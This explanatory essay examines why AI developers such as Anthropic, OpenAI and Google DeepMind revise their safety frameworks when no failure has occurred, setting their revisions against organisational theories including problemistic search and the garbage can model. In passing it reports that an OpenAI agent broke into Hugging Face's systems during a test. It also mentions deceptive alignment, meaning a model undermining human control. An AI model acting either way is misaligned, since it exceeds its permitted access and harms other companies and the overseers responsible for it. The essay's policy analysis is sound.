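# Why organisations revise AI safety policies when no failure has been observed

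## What counts as revising a safety policy without a failure

An AI safety policy is a written set of rules on how an organisation will keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models write such policies for themselves, and governments write laws, orders and codes that bind those companies. Both change often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. Yet these policies deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and no developer has reported such a catastrophe.

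Revising a safety policy without a failure is odd on one standard account of how organisations change. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms look for new rules only when results fall short of a target, rather than searching continually for the best possible rules. A firm sets this target, which Cyert and March called an aspiration level, from its own past results and those of comparable firms. When results fall short, managers look first for remedies close to the symptom and to what they already do, and they stop at something good enough. Cyert and March called this problemistic search. For a policy against catastrophes, the target is zero and the observed number is zero every year, so the theory predicts that nobody will look for new rules.

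### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reduces the idea to two parts. The developer defines in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without further protection, and it commits to a response if those conditions arise.

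The second version of OpenAI's framework, which the research nonprofit METR quotes at length in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), illustrates this. For each area of danger, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how severe harm could come about. It uses the threat model to set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a fresh decision. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the threshold called High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI designs its tests to draw out everything the model can do. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the next threshold, Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

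Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. All twelve describe how the developer will update the text.

The thresholds measure capability because developers use it as a stand-in for risk. Pistillo writes that developers presume certain levels of capability pose an unacceptable risk without protective measures. A framework of this kind should therefore take effect before anyone is harmed, normally in response to a test result. This makes revision without an observed failure somewhat less puzzling, since waiting for a disaster before revising the framework would mean waiting for the harm it is meant to prevent.

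The smallest unit of a safety policy is the commitment, which Zhu (2026) defines in *Silent Revision*, a study of the published versions of developers' frameworks, as a statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice at any strength, from "must" to "may". A revision is a change to the text, not to how staff apply it. Zhu calls a change material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, the extent of disclosure, or the consequence that follows. For example, Microsoft's first framework committed the company to discuss improvements every six months, and the February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve. This change is material, though modest, whereas new wording at the same strength would not be material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research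 and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report.

A government rule differs from a company's framework in who writes it, whom it binds and who can change it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A statute requires a legislature, but a president can issue an executive order alone or revoke a predecessor's. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

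Some government rules now cover how companies revise their own safety policies. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but each developer still describes its own thresholds, so a developer that edits its framework changes part of what the law requires of it. Within thirty days of any material change, the developer must publish the new text with a justification. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, requires them to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

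### Harm, incidents, near misses and test results

"Failure" can mean several things, including harm, an incident or a near miss. Harm is damage that has occurred, such as an injury, a theft or a hospital losing the use of its computers. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits in the real world, so an incident can occur without harming anyone. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either by luck or because someone caught the problem late.

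A worrying test result is weaker evidence than any of these. It shows that a model could do something dangerous, but if the evaluation went well, nothing dangerous happened during it. For example, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concludes from evaluations and other evidence that its Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. This finding is about what the model can do, so it would hold even if nobody ever misused the model.

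Tests can also turn into incidents. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. On any sensible reading, the test became an incident once the agent entered another company's systems.

Whether a policy was revised without a failure can depend on how "failure" is defined. Suppose a firm's framework requires one employee to approve any software its model writes for a client. The model writes a faulty update to a client's payment system, and the employee approves it by mistake. A colleague who happens to be looking at the queue cancels the update a minute before it would have run. The firm tells nobody outside the company. A month later, it publishes a new version of its framework that requires approval from two employees.

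Whether the firm revised its policy without a failure depends on what counts as one. If failure means harm, there was none, because nobody lost any money. If it means an incident, there was none either, because the model stayed within its permitted limits and the update never ran. If near misses count, a failure did come first, and the revision is a typical case of problemistic search (search prompted by a problem), including its remedy, which is more of what the firm was already doing. An outsider would consider the revision unprompted under any of these definitions, because they would not know about the cancelled update.

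### The working definition

When comparing explanations, a revision counts as made without a failure if no publicly known incident at that organisation, of the kind the policy covers, prompted the change.

The definition says "publicly known" because developers do not generally publish their near misses, and some revisions that look unprompted from outside may have had a cause that insiders know. "Of the kind the policy covers" excludes unrelated failures. For example, a chatbot libelling a politician is not evidence that a biological weapons threshold was in the wrong place. "At that organisation" means that a developer that rewrites its rules after a rival's accident still counts as revising without a failure of its own. This is debatable, since Cyert and March let firms draw targets from the results of others. But an organisation that acts on another's failure needs a reason to think the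 lesson applies to it, and that reason is part of what needs explaining.

"Prompted" is the hardest word to apply, because it requires a cause and the record usually shows only the order of events. The developer's own explanation helps, but on Zhu's strict count, developers' published accounts of their revisions do not identify 64% of the material changes, and so can hardly explain them. Some cases are also mixed. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with both the breach and Astra's approach to the Critical threshold, so it falls at least partly outside the definition.

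A revision prompted by a near miss or a test result still counts as a revision without a failure. A defender of Cyert and March could object that this definition creates the puzzle, because a model that is more dangerous than its developer hoped has fallen below target, and their theory predicts that such a shortfall will lead to a search for new rules. The objection has some merit, but it confuses a shortfall in the model with a shortfall in the policy. When a model crosses a threshold and the framework already contains an adequate response, the framework needs no revision. The result reveals a fault in the policy only if the prescribed response is missing, unworkable or too weak. Counting every alarming evaluation as a failure would also make revision without a failure rare by definition, and it would hide the difference between a developer that rewrites its rules after an accident and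 one that does so after reading a test report.

### How often it happens

Twelve developers have published a safety framework, and Zhu finds that seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions by July 2026. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had issued one each. The figure of twelve depends a little on which documents one counts, since METR's March 2025 edition of the same comparison notes that IBM and Samsung have published similar ones. The dates below come from Zhu's corpus.

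| Developer and framework | First public version | Later labelled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: 19 Sep 2023 | 2.0: 15 Oct 2024; 2.1: 31 Mar 2025; 2.2: 14 May 2025; 3.0: 24 Feb 2026; 3.1: 2 Apr 2026; 3.2: 29 Apr 2026; 3.3: 26 May 2026; 3.4: 8 Jul 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta: 18 Dec 2023 | 2: 15 Apr 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0: 17 May 2024 | 2.0: 4 Feb 2025; 3.0: 22 Sep 2025; 3.1: 17 Apr 2026 |
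| Naver, AI Safety Framework | 17 Jun 2024 | 2.0: 7 Jul 2026 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (later Advanced AI Scaling Framework) | 1.1: 3 Feb 2025 | 2: 7 Apr 2026 |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1: 8 Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (later renamed) | Draft: 10 Feb 2025 | Second draft: 20 Feb 2025; 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |

Developers moved from one labelled version to the next nineteen times, eight of them at Anthropic. This count is a poor guide to how much changed. Zhu counts 86 material changes between Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.0, but only one between xAI's two drafts of February 2025. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text without changing the version label, mostly to make small corrections.

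Related documents continued to change in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October Anthropic removed a goal from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion list of safety projects with target dates. It explains in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had completed the goal early, so success can also lead to a revision. Ten days later, CNA reported, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and is not a safety framework.

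### Five explanations

Scholars of organisations and observers of the AI industry offer five main explanations for why safety policies are revised without an observed failure. The planned learning view is that organisations expect to know more later and arrange in advance to revise their policies when they do. The garbage can model holds that decisions arise when separate flows of problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing meet by chance. The policy window view concerns governments, which change their rules in short periods when a problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide. The competition view is that a developer changes its commitments because they put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, as critics suspected of Anthropic's version 3.0. The view from law and imitation is that organisations rewrite their policies to fit new legal duties and to resemble peers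 that outsiders already regard as responsible.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same document. For example, a developer may revise its framework because an annual review is due, add a chapter on reporting because of a new statute, and change a single threshold because of a rival's latest release.

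## The view that revisions are planned learning

On the planned learning view, a safety policy that changes before anything goes wrong is working as intended. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the policy writer Holden Karnofsky defend some form of this view. Developers had to write their first rules before anyone understood the risks well, so some were certain to be wrong. It is better to find the mistakes through tests, forecasts and everyday use than through an accident.

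Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the argument most fully. He begins with industries that manage risk well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies only a limited set of a power plant's risks, those that could damage the reactor core. The Food and Drug Administration generally asks for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators that it can specify beforehand. AI developers have no equivalent. The worry about biological weapons concerns models that did not yet exist when he wrote, so there were no case histories to study and no statistics for estimating how often things go wrong. Developers might find good answers only after the dangerous models existed, and Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades.

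Karnofsky proposes that developers treat safety policies as technology companies treat products, by releasing an early version, using it, noticing the faults and improving it. Others would delay either AI development or regulation until risk management matures, but he finds neither option attractive because the wait could be long. He compares the first safety frameworks to a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth releasing. Such a framework will often be vague and thinly justified, so he suggests that critics pay less attention to its lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it, and to whether the company lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

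On this argument, a lack of revisions is what needs explaining. In December 2024, Karnofsky complained that companies had published few updates, and he wanted them to publish more and to do so sooner.

The companies had also announced that they would revise their policies. Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory", OpenAI labelled its own a beta version and described its thresholds as speculative, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". These statements came before the revisions, so they were not excuses made up afterwards. They are still weak evidence of planned learning, because a company that has promised to change its rules can cite that promise for any change.

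Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He therefore has a stake in whether people credit or distrust developers that revise their policies often, though the merits of his argument don't depend on that stake.

### From an if-then commitment to a new version

Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitment" for a framework's pairing of a dangerous ability with a promised response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and security controls.

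Either half of an if-then promise can be faulty. The "if" condition may be ambiguous, or the test for it may measure the wrong ability. The "then" may require a precaution that nobody knows how to build, or a burdensome one that prevents little harm.

A scheduled review gives staff an occasion to look for such faults. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, in which the company must review its earlier decisions and explain any departures from its stated practices. About once a year it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Some developers now have legal deadlines for review as well. If test results or forecasts that arrive between reviews show that a rule is too vague, too strict or too lax, the company rewrites it and publishes the new text with a log of the changes. The new text then goes through the same cycle.

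Anthropic's first year under its policy is an example of this cycle. Its online log of revisions lists four ways it fell short of the letter of the 2023 version (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It replaced some placeholder tests of model autonomy with better ones without also amending the policy's text, which the policy required on one reading. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for between current models and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

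This review led to version 2.0 in October 2024. The new version lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. It also replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue, using the best available evidence, that a model was still far from the thresholds.

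No accident prompted the revision, and the reasons given are specific enough to dispute. But each of those changes relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just broken or found awkward. A company would do that whether it had learned that the rule was bad or found a good rule inconvenient. The same revision also tightened the policy in places, which supports the learning view. For example, it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic again reviewed what had proved feasible when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, although competition had more to do with that rewrite.

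### Learning from events that did not happen

The planned learning view must explain how organisations learn about catastrophes that have never occurred. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz offered an explanation in "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (1991), an article on organisations whose history offers too few examples to learn from. March and Cyert had earlier argued that firms search for new rules when results fall short.

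March, Sproull and Tamuz observed that organisations learn more from a few events than the number of events would suggest. They examine a single event in great detail and interpret it in several ways. They also treat events that almost happened, which the article calls near-histories, as experience. Airlines, for example, have few collisions to study but many near collisions, and each pilot's report of a near collision adds to what they know. Organisations also use simulations and scenarios to construct hypothetical histories of events that never happened.

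The reasoning is statistical. Events could have gone many ways, and observing one outcome reveals little about how likely the others were. A year without an AI catastrophe is compatible with an annual risk of one in a million or one in ten. An organisation that waits for a failure before revising its policies will learn very slowly, and only after terrible harm.

A safety evaluation is a hypothetical history in this sense. Researchers set up a situation in which a model could help someone make a weapon or sabotage its developer's work, and record what it does. A forecast of what next year's models will be able to do is even more hypothetical. If evaluations and forecasts count as experience, a developer can fall short of its target without any harm occurring, which largely resolves the puzzle about Cyert and March's theory.

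March, Sproull and Tamuz also recognised that this kind of learning can go wrong. They distinguished reliable learning, in which members of an organisation come to share a stable interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation helps them understand and predict events. A company can therefore agree firmly on the wrong lesson. A near miss is ambiguous even to honest observers, because a pilot who avoids a collision has shown both that the danger is real and that the safeguards worked. Later experiments have tested which lesson people draw. An organisation also builds its own assumptions into the hypothetical histories it writes. At an AI developer, the people who design the test, interpret the result and revise the rule all work for a company that wants to release the model.

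Outside review is the obvious remedy. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It published one review of the text it had received and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR was involved while Anthropic was still correcting its account of the risk, without anyone having to be harmed first.

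### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's announcement of its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 closely fits the learning view. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, the company said it believed the risks were beyond the capabilities of present models. It expected the framework to "evolve significantly" as the company learned from using it, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

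The planned revision, version 2.0, came out in February 2025. In the announcement, "Updating the Frontier Safety Framework", the company said the new text resulted from consulting outside experts and applying the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0. The framework now recommended a level of security for each critical capability level, the company's term for a capability threshold, and set out a more consistent procedure for safeguards on released models. It also added an approach to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control.

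In September 2025 the company announced version 3.0 in "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", again citing lessons from earlier versions and work with outside experts. This version added a threshold for models that people could misuse for harmful manipulation, meaning substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended safety reviews, which had concentrated on public launches, to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and, judging by its number, was probably a smaller change.

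The four versions came out about nine, eight and seven months apart. Regular review would produce such even gaps and accidents probably would not, though three gaps are too few to prove much. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 mostly added risks and procedures, which also fits the learning view, since a company that only wanted more freedom would have had little reason to add a threshold for manipulation.

The weakness of this view is that the stated reasons are so general that "lessons learned" could describe almost any edit. The manipulation threshold is the strongest example of planned learning, because Google DeepMind linked it to its own research on how generative AI can manipulate people. The company did not say which test or experience prompted most of the other changes, so an outsider cannot tell whether they reflect learning or ordinary redrafting.

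### The thresholds Anthropic redefined in 2026

Anthropic has disclosed more about its reasons. Its August 2026 risk report listed two thresholds as updated, one for automated AI research and one for novel weapons, and these are a better test of the learning view.

The research threshold exists because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger before anyone has prepared for it. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. About five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement.

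In the policy's illustration, a normal year might bring three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency in using it, for a ninefold gain. These gains compound, so two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the pace means making roughly that gain in one year. Doubling the number of researchers, or how much each one does, might fall well short of that.

By November the choice of wording mattered a great deal. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported that month that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it deserves little weight as a measurement.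 Even so, if the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic would have been far past it, while under the reading Anthropic chose, it was still unclear whether the company had crossed it. Anthropic said that the April edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. That may accurately describe what the drafters had always meant, but for readers who thought the old text referred to productivity, the edit removed a threshold that Anthropic would already have crossed.

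Anthropic changed the same threshold again in July, in version 3.4. Staff had raised a case in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress are drying up, so the overall pace stays constant or falls. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. If the two effects are cancelling out, they may well continue to do so. The company added in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is probably the best example for the planned learning view, because Anthropic found a gap in its rule through discussion and published the question, its answer and its reasoning.

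The change to the novel weapons threshold is harder to defend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The policy now describes a well-funded team using a model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. When Anthropic made the change in May, it said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

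In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met it under the old wording. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use once a model crosses this threshold, so narrowing it delays that step.

The timing of the revisions doesn't show whether they came from learning, because a developer learns most about a vague threshold when a model comes close enough to test it, which is also when the developer has most to gain from moving it. The quality of the explanation is a better guide. Anthropic described the hard case for the research threshold and argued for its answer, but it explained the change to the weapons threshold in only half a sentence of its changelog, so readers have to trust that the change was an improvement.

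Still, critics can make this objection only because Anthropic published both wordings and the August finding. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he was wrong to doubt that the reports would be worth much, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

### Declaring the research threshold met

Three months after the August report, Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met the research threshold. A prospectus describes a company's business and risks to investors before a share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote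 that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy in force since July treats the threshold as met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubled pace that AI has plausibly brought about and that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company applied this text without revising it. One day earlier, it had published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

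There is a good argument for basing decisions on expectations. Benchmark scores lag because by the time a model gets a high score, the research behind it is complete. A developer that waits for the trend to show in the scores will decide about its safeguards too late. Anthropic acted on what March, Sproull and Tamuz call a hypothetical history, as the learning view recommends.

METR's report of 5 November provides some independent evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from mid-August to late October and let it interview employees. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company began the project earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.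 Its estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the doubling that the threshold requires. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also gave reasons for caution. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger.

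METR also found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. The report gave a factor of less than 2, based on the company's leading indicators. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that it looked to her as if the threshold had already been crossed, in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

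The order of events looks like learning: an August estimate just under the line, a critical outside review on 5 November and a new determination on 10 November. But a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell buyers about serious risks, and the same filing set a price range for shares worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The share sale probably explains where and when the public found out. It explains less well why Anthropic moved from "may imminently meet" to "met", since the prospectus already contained the weaker warning.

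Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing them. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. That is a reasonable answer, but the public still cannot judge whether Anthropic's conclusion is sound.

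It is also unclear how much the decision obliges Anthropic to do. At this threshold the company plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. But the decision is based on future models, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, so a reader cannot tell which model, if any, triggers that requirement. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications".

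### The delayed training run and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, from November to January. The company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the pre-training delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January.

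Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before it trains its next generation of models. The company used the delay to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates) against theft, improve its models' alignment and fix more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It is moving over 100 additional employees to safety projects. The 14-day wait applies after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier of capability. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use.

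Amodei wrote that the "delay was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred, and that the company had acted "proactively". His wider reasoning is close to Karnofsky's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers choose to do, so there is no reason to wait for an accident before choosing more carefully.

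Neither measure changed Anthropic's safety framework when announced. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that the company may pause development even when no rule requires it to, and the company used that freedom for the delay. The 14-day wait is a new rule, but Amodei presented it as an experiment, one of several voluntary steps he hopes to formalise over time. A count of revised documents would miss both measures, although the six-week delay was probably a greater burden on Anthropic than most of the edits in its changelog.

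Amodei's account is harder to accept as it stands because Anthropic had disclosed cybersecurity incidents that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited them in its August risk report when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Amodei's denial rules out a new or hidden incident as the cause of the delay, but the summer's incidents may still have persuaded the company that its old standard was too low. If they did, the delay came partly from ordinary learning from failure, of the kind that Cyert and March described, and is at best mixed evidence for the planned learning view.

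Anthropic also listed its shares that month. Amodei recommends that the law impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. Reuters links the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next. He also considers six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

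However, Anthropic has announced that it delayed a training run alone, which weakens the suspicion that it would make no sacrifices by itself. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The planned learning view better explains why there is a waiting period than why it lasts 14 days. Perhaps the number is a first guess, which Karnofsky's approach encourages. In that case Anthropic should eventually change it and say what it learned from the shorter wait. If the period stays at 14 days while the models contribute more and more to research, pressure from rivals becomes the more likely explanation.

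## The garbage can view: problems, solutions and decision-makers that meet by timing

In the garbage can model, different people produce problems and solutions separately, for their own reasons, and a decision combines whichever ones happen to be present when the organisation has to decide. In the planned learning view, by contrast, staff first find a fault in a rule, then look for a remedy and adopt it. Under the garbage can model, a safety policy could change although nothing had gone wrong, because a review was due and someone already had a proposal.

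*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) draws on studies of universities to explain decisions in which people share no clear goal and only some of them are paying attention. James March had developed the theory of problemistic search with Richard Cyert nine years earlier.

Olsen later described a case that all three had watched at the University of California, Irvine, where a committee was looking for a new dean. Professors who came to one meeting were travelling during the next. March was the current dean, and members wrongly took his silence about the applicants to mean that he did not support them. The committee chose none of the candidates, and its head became dean.

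### The three conditions

Cohen and colleagues gave the name "organized anarchies" to organisations, or single decisions within them, that have three properties.

The organisation's preferences are unclear. Its members want inconsistent or ill-defined things, and they often learn what the organisation wants by seeing what it does. Its technology, meaning its ways of getting results rather than its machines, is also unclear to members, so they rely on trial and error and on lessons from past accidents. Finally, participation is fluid. People give different amounts of time to different matters, and those who turn up for one decision may not turn up for the next.

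Universities fit this description well, but the paper attributes the three properties to every organisation part of the time. The theory is therefore meant to describe only part of what almost any organisation does.

Under these conditions nobody can follow the usual advice to set a goal, list the options and pick the best. Cohen and colleagues concede that the garbage can process "does not resolve problems well", but it lets an organisation make choices, and solve some problems, even when its members disagree about goals and are busy with other matters. This is a strong reason to take the model seriously for AI safety policies, because a developer that waited for agreement on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable might never publish one.

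### Four flows, and solutions that come before problems

The model has four flows: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities.

A problem is any concern of people inside or outside the organisation. It may be about the work, pay, status, a career, an ideology or a crisis in the news. People can bring any of these to a meeting about something else.

A solution is somebody's product. The paper's example is a computer, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question". The computer already exists, its maker wants to sell it, and payroll is one of several problems that would justify buying it. In the textbook account, a firm has trouble with its payroll first, then searches for a remedy and discovers the computer.

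The same thing can happen inside an organisation. A lawyer may have a model clause from a previous job, or an analyst may have a method that has worked elsewhere. Each has a solution before anyone has raised the problem, and a reason to keep it ready. Cohen and colleagues add that people often cannot say what the question is until they know the answer. For example, a firm might not think of its payroll as slow until someone demonstrates a faster machine.

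Participants must leave one decision to join another, so their attendance depends on what else is happening as well as on how much the decision matters.

Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as signing a contract, filling a post or allocating money. They arise regularly, whether or not anyone has a pressing problem.

In the model, each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. What ends up in it depends on which other cans are available and how they are labelled, on what people are producing at the time, and on how soon someone takes the can away. The flows are mostly independent of one another, so timing largely determines which problems get paired with which solutions. A committee might adopt a different policy if it met a month later, even with the same members holding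 the same views.

### How the simulation works

Cohen and colleagues turned these ideas into a computer program and printed the code at the end of the paper. Each run lasts 20 periods and has 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 decision-makers. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods.

The program measures work in units of "energy". Each problem takes a certain amount of energy to solve, and each decision-maker can give a certain amount per period. Together, the ten decision-makers have 5.5 units per period. The program multiplies this by a solution coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how easily the organisation can find solutions. The coefficient is 0.6 in all the reported runs, so 3.3 units take effect per period, or 66 over the whole run.

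Three rules connect the flows.

- The organisation makes a choice once the energy spent on it, added up over time, equals or exceeds the combined needs of all the problems attached to it at that moment.
- Each decision-maker works on one choice per period, always the one closest to completion among those open to that person.
- Each problem attaches to one choice per period, and here too the program picks the one closest to completion among those open to the problem.

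The paper varies four features of the organisation, including the load, which is the energy needed to solve each problem. A problem needs 1.1 units of energy under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy load, so solving all 20 problems takes 22, 44 or 66 units. Even under the heaviest load, the organisation has just enough energy, in principle, to solve every problem.

The access structure determines which problems can attach to which choices. If access is unsegmented, any problem can attach to any choice. If it is hierarchical, the most important problems can attach to every choice, but only two problems can attach to the most important choice. If it is specialised, each problem can attach to only one choice, and two problems can attach to each choice.

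The decision structure applies the same three patterns to people. Everyone may take part in every choice, important choices may be reserved for important people, or each person may have a single choice to make. The last feature is how energy is divided. Important people may have less energy than others, the same amount or more.

Cohen and colleagues simulated 81 kinds of organisation, one for each combination of four features with three versions each. They ran each kind with two random orders of arrival for the choices and two for the problems, for a total of 324 runs.

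In the verbal theory, particular solutions wait for particular problems. The program contains no individual solutions, only the coefficient of 0.6, so its results cannot show that solutions come before problems. That idea is the part of the theory most relevant to revising a policy without a failure, and it rests on the paper's examples and the studies of universities behind the paper.

### A worked example

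Suppose a company has to renew its office lease, and employees have attached two complaints to the decision, one about parking and one about heating. Each complaint needs 1.1 units of energy. Four managers work on the lease, and each supplies 0.55 units per month. These are the paper's values for a light load and equal energy.

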